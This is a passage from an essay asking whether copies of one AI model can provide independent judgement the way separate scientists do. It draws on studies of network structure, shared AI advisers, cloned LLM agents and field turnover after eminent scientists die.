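The fully connected groups did better at first. But players quickly copied whoever was ahead, and once a group had made progress on one path, starting again on the other meant accepting worse remedies for a while. Every partly connected group that found both ingredients then combined them.

The game was designed to reward combining the two paths. Derex and Boyd mention an earlier experiment in which players could reach any solution from any other, and better-connected groups did better. They also point out that players could learn a mixture just by looking at it, while small isolated groups in real life often lose skills. Using a later model, Derex, Perreault and Boyd found in *Divide and conquer* (2018) that an intermediate degree of separation works best.

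The software kept the students apart, so an owner of copies could separate them the same way. But in three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met. Copies with the same weights would be especially likely to take the same path unless someone sent them down different ones.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

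People who can't merge their knowledge can still become more alike by consulting the same source. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 scientists, each with 20 yes-or-no choices about beliefs, tools and methods. The value of each choice depends on five others, so a change that helps one scientist may not help another. Each round, a scientist copies a more successful colleague, asks an AI adviser or changes one choice at random, and keeps the change only if it helps.

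In one version, the adviser passes on four of the choices made by one of the ten most successful scientists. The scientists' lists became alike faster than without AI, and the community did well at first but then got stuck on a poor solution. In another version, the adviser personalises its advice by trying all 16 combinations of those four choices and recommending the best one for the scientist who asked. This community did best when scientists replaced a quarter of their copying from colleagues with consulting the adviser. When they replaced three-quarters of it, the community also got stuck. At that higher rate, a community still did well if only half its scientists had the personalised adviser, apparently because the others kept exploring.

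These advisers follow simple rules, and the shared one generates no ideas of its own, so the simulation can't show how good a real model's advice would be. Frequent personalised advice helped on a much more complicated problem. But copies of a model are a more extreme case than any of the simulated scientists, because the same weights produce every suggestion they consider. An owner can't leave half of the copies without an adviser, but could mix them with people or other models.

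Could copies instead grow apart by talking to each other? Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, asked eight copies of Qwen3-122B to divide up a budget. Half received a document favouring one set of priorities, and the rest received a document favouring another. The copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, but only with copies that had the same document. Before and afterwards, they took a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets.

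The copies that had talked changed their answers more than copies that had only received the documents. In two budget scenarios, the difference was about 0.18 points per personality trait on a five-point scale. Copies that spent the same number of steps reasoning alone changed almost as much as those that talked, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Much of the change therefore seems to come from accumulating a longer history, whether or not the copies talk.

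Copies can also change without becoming more different from one another. In one scenario, copies that had talked became more extraverted and more neurotic, compared with copies that had not, in all eight repetitions of the experiment, so separate groups had changed partly in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues argue that researchers should count a group of copies that has talked as one observation, because its members have influenced each other. This is a sensible precaution, for the same reason that correlated judges count as fewer independent ones, but their data show little sign of the problem. The strongest correlation between copies in the same group, 0.13, was among copies that had not talked.

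The weights never changed, so these copies differed only in the stored record of their conversations. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the changes last.

### Why an owner would pool anyway

When a copy repeats an experiment because it didn't have another copy's result, the owner pays for the repeat. Once one copy has learned a skill through further training, giving that skill to the rest costs very little. A company that keeps its copies apart may also get results later than a competitor that connects them, since connected groups are faster in both the simulations and the virus game.

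Having a single owner could also help preserve variety. Zollman (2025) reviews this research in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and describes exploration as a public good. A scientist who tries an option that is probably worse bears the likely loss, while everyone shares the benefit, so self-interested scientists may explore too little. Someone who owns all the copies gets the whole benefit and can justify assigning a hundred of them to unlikely ideas.

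But the owner would need to know when this is worthwhile. Zollman's review finds that diversity helps mainly with hard problems, and it is often unclear in advance whether a problem is hard. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that arrangements that keep scientists' approaches varied can do harm if they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

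The harm from pooling also depends on what the owner pools. Copies that share all their results can still follow orders to pursue different approaches, like the stubborn researchers Rosenstock and colleagues recommend. Merging the copies' weights would do more harm, because it could remove differences in skill and habit that nobody had noticed and so nobody could order the copies to restore. The owner could store each copy's weights before merging them. Unlike a scientist, who can't go back to how they thought before reading a colleague's paper, a stored copy can resume from exactly where it stopped. But it learns nothing in storage, so storing copies preserves old differences without creating new ones.

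### Do fields need their leaders to leave?

People often stay with one approach because changing is hard. For about twenty years, the Moscow group reported high Q values for sapphire that nobody elsewhere could match. A person with no other skills to fall back on may persist where someone with more options would have given up, and this can give a group the stubbornness it needs.

But a committed leader can also keep other people out. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent US life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. The researchers used a program that finds papers on similar subjects to mark out 3,076 small fields around the scientists' recent work, then compared these with more than 31,000 similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

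After the death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than the comparison would predict, while non-collaborators published 8.6% more. After five years, the increase made up for the decline. The increase was greatest among the most influential papers, with non-collaborators publishing about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations and no more that ranked in the bottom quarter.

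Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the field before. They addressed the field's central topics but drew on other literature, and most of the additional papers cited no work from the field. The newcomers did not usually overturn the field's accepted views.

The dead scientists had rarely kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a leading figure. The increase was larger when the dead scientist had been more eminent, which supports this explanation. It seemed smaller where the scientist's former co-authors sat on grant panels or received much of the field's funding, though this evidence is weaker.

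Retiring a copy may not have the same effect. If one copy has led a project for years, retiring it removes its notes and any skills it gained through further training. But its successor would usually have the same original weights and tend to prefer the same approaches. The other copies resemble the co-authors in the study, who stayed in the field and sometimes helped keep it closed. There would also be no outsiders to enter the field unless people or different models worked on the subject too.

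An owner could come closer to the effect of a scientist's death by removing what the copies defer to. Agents in the 936-agent study crowded around an early leader when they could see each other's scores, so hiding the scores or clearing the shared record might open a field without retiring any copies. Retiring the whole model would come closer still, but a new model trained on much the same text, including its predecessor's papers, might have many of the same preferences.

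The useful side of commitment would be easier to imitate. An owner could give a copy a fixed budget and forbid it to change its line of work. The copy wouldn't need the courage or the lack of alternatives that keeps a person going. But the owner could lift the restriction at any time, and would be most tempted to do so when the work looked hopeless, which is when stubbornness matters most. A scientist, by contrast, can't transfer years of training to another project. To make a copy's commitment equally firm, the owner would have to give up control, for example by handing the copy and its budget to an independent institute.

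### Twenty years in one laboratory

Even a copy that kept to one line of work would have started with the same training as the other copies, while two scientists have been becoming different since childhood. Does it matter that the scientists' differences began so early?

A copy might start work in a chemistry laboratory with its own robot body and stay for twenty years, its weights changing as it learns, without ever being merged with another copy. After one day, it would have seen a result that the other copies hadn't, so it would have a good reason to disagree with them. But at this stage it would differ from a fresh copy only in its notes, so a fresh copy given those notes would carry on just as well. The same was true of the copies in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, because giving another copy the record of their conversations would have transferred the change in their answers.

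After some years, the notes would no longer convey everything the resident copy had learned. The resident might see that a reaction was going wrong, while a newcomer with the same notes and the same view of the flask saw nothing unusual. It then seems reasonable to call the resident a separate inquirer about that laboratory's chemistry, though perhaps not about anything else. If both were asked about the causes of inflation, they would probably still make the same mistakes, because nothing in those twenty years would have changed how the resident thinks about economics. A copy therefore becomes separate gradually, one subject at a time.

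If a machine made an exact duplicate of a fifty-year-old chemist, both chemists would remember a childhood and have thirty years of practice and a human body. They might take jobs in different cities, but on the first day a journal would gain almost nothing by asking one to review the other's paper, since the reviewer would overlook whatever the author had. They would be two people, each able to suffer or succeed without the other, but as judges of chemistry they would count as little more than one. So a full human life doesn't make someone an independent inquirer unless it has also been separate from the other inquirers' lives.

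Twenty years later, the two chemists have worked with different colleagues and had different failures. Most people would accept them as two independent scientists in the areas where their work has diverged, even though they share a childhood, a doctorate and perhaps some lifelong dislikes. It would then be hard to deny the same status to the resident copy, which has also spent twenty years apart from the other copies.

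One way to resist this conclusion is to doubt that a model's weights would change as much in twenty years as a chemist's brain does. How much they would change depends on progress in continual learning.

The other argument is that early differences matter more than late ones because they build on each other. A child who likes insects reads about them, and so notices more of them. By the time a copy begins its separate life, shared training has already settled how it will interpret most of what it meets. The duplicated chemist has the same disadvantage, having parted from the other at fifty. Its size depends on how much learning came before the split, and a developer can move the split earlier without giving the models a childhood, by training them separately from the start on different texts. That would be expensive, and the results would no longer be copies.

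Another difference is that nobody can merge the two chemists, while the resident copy stays separate for twenty years only if its owner decides every year not to merge it. The possibility of a merger doesn't by itself change what the copy knows.

### By definition, by choice or not at all

Very little of the variety among scientists depends by definition on their living separate lives. Once all inquirers share something, it no longer distinguishes them, so complete pooling would remove every difference between them. No one can make a fresh judgement of a result after seeing how the others judged it. If some experiences can be known only by having them, someone has to have them, though it is an open question whether a merged copy would then know what they were like. These limits apply to people as much as to copies.

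Much more depends on cost and choice. Copies could withhold results from each other for a time, keep to an unpopular approach, practise for twenty years in one place or learn from different texts from the start. Human scientists do most of these things without anyone planning it, because they can't merge or easily start again. Somebody would have to pay for copies to stay separate, and keep refusing the savings from pooling.

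Some kinds of variety among scientists don't require separate lives. Ten copies of a model can start in ten directions at once if someone gives them different instructions, and a few can keep testing a treatment after the rest have given up on it, even while all of them share every result. Childhood matters because it comes early and differs from person to person, and training can have both features.
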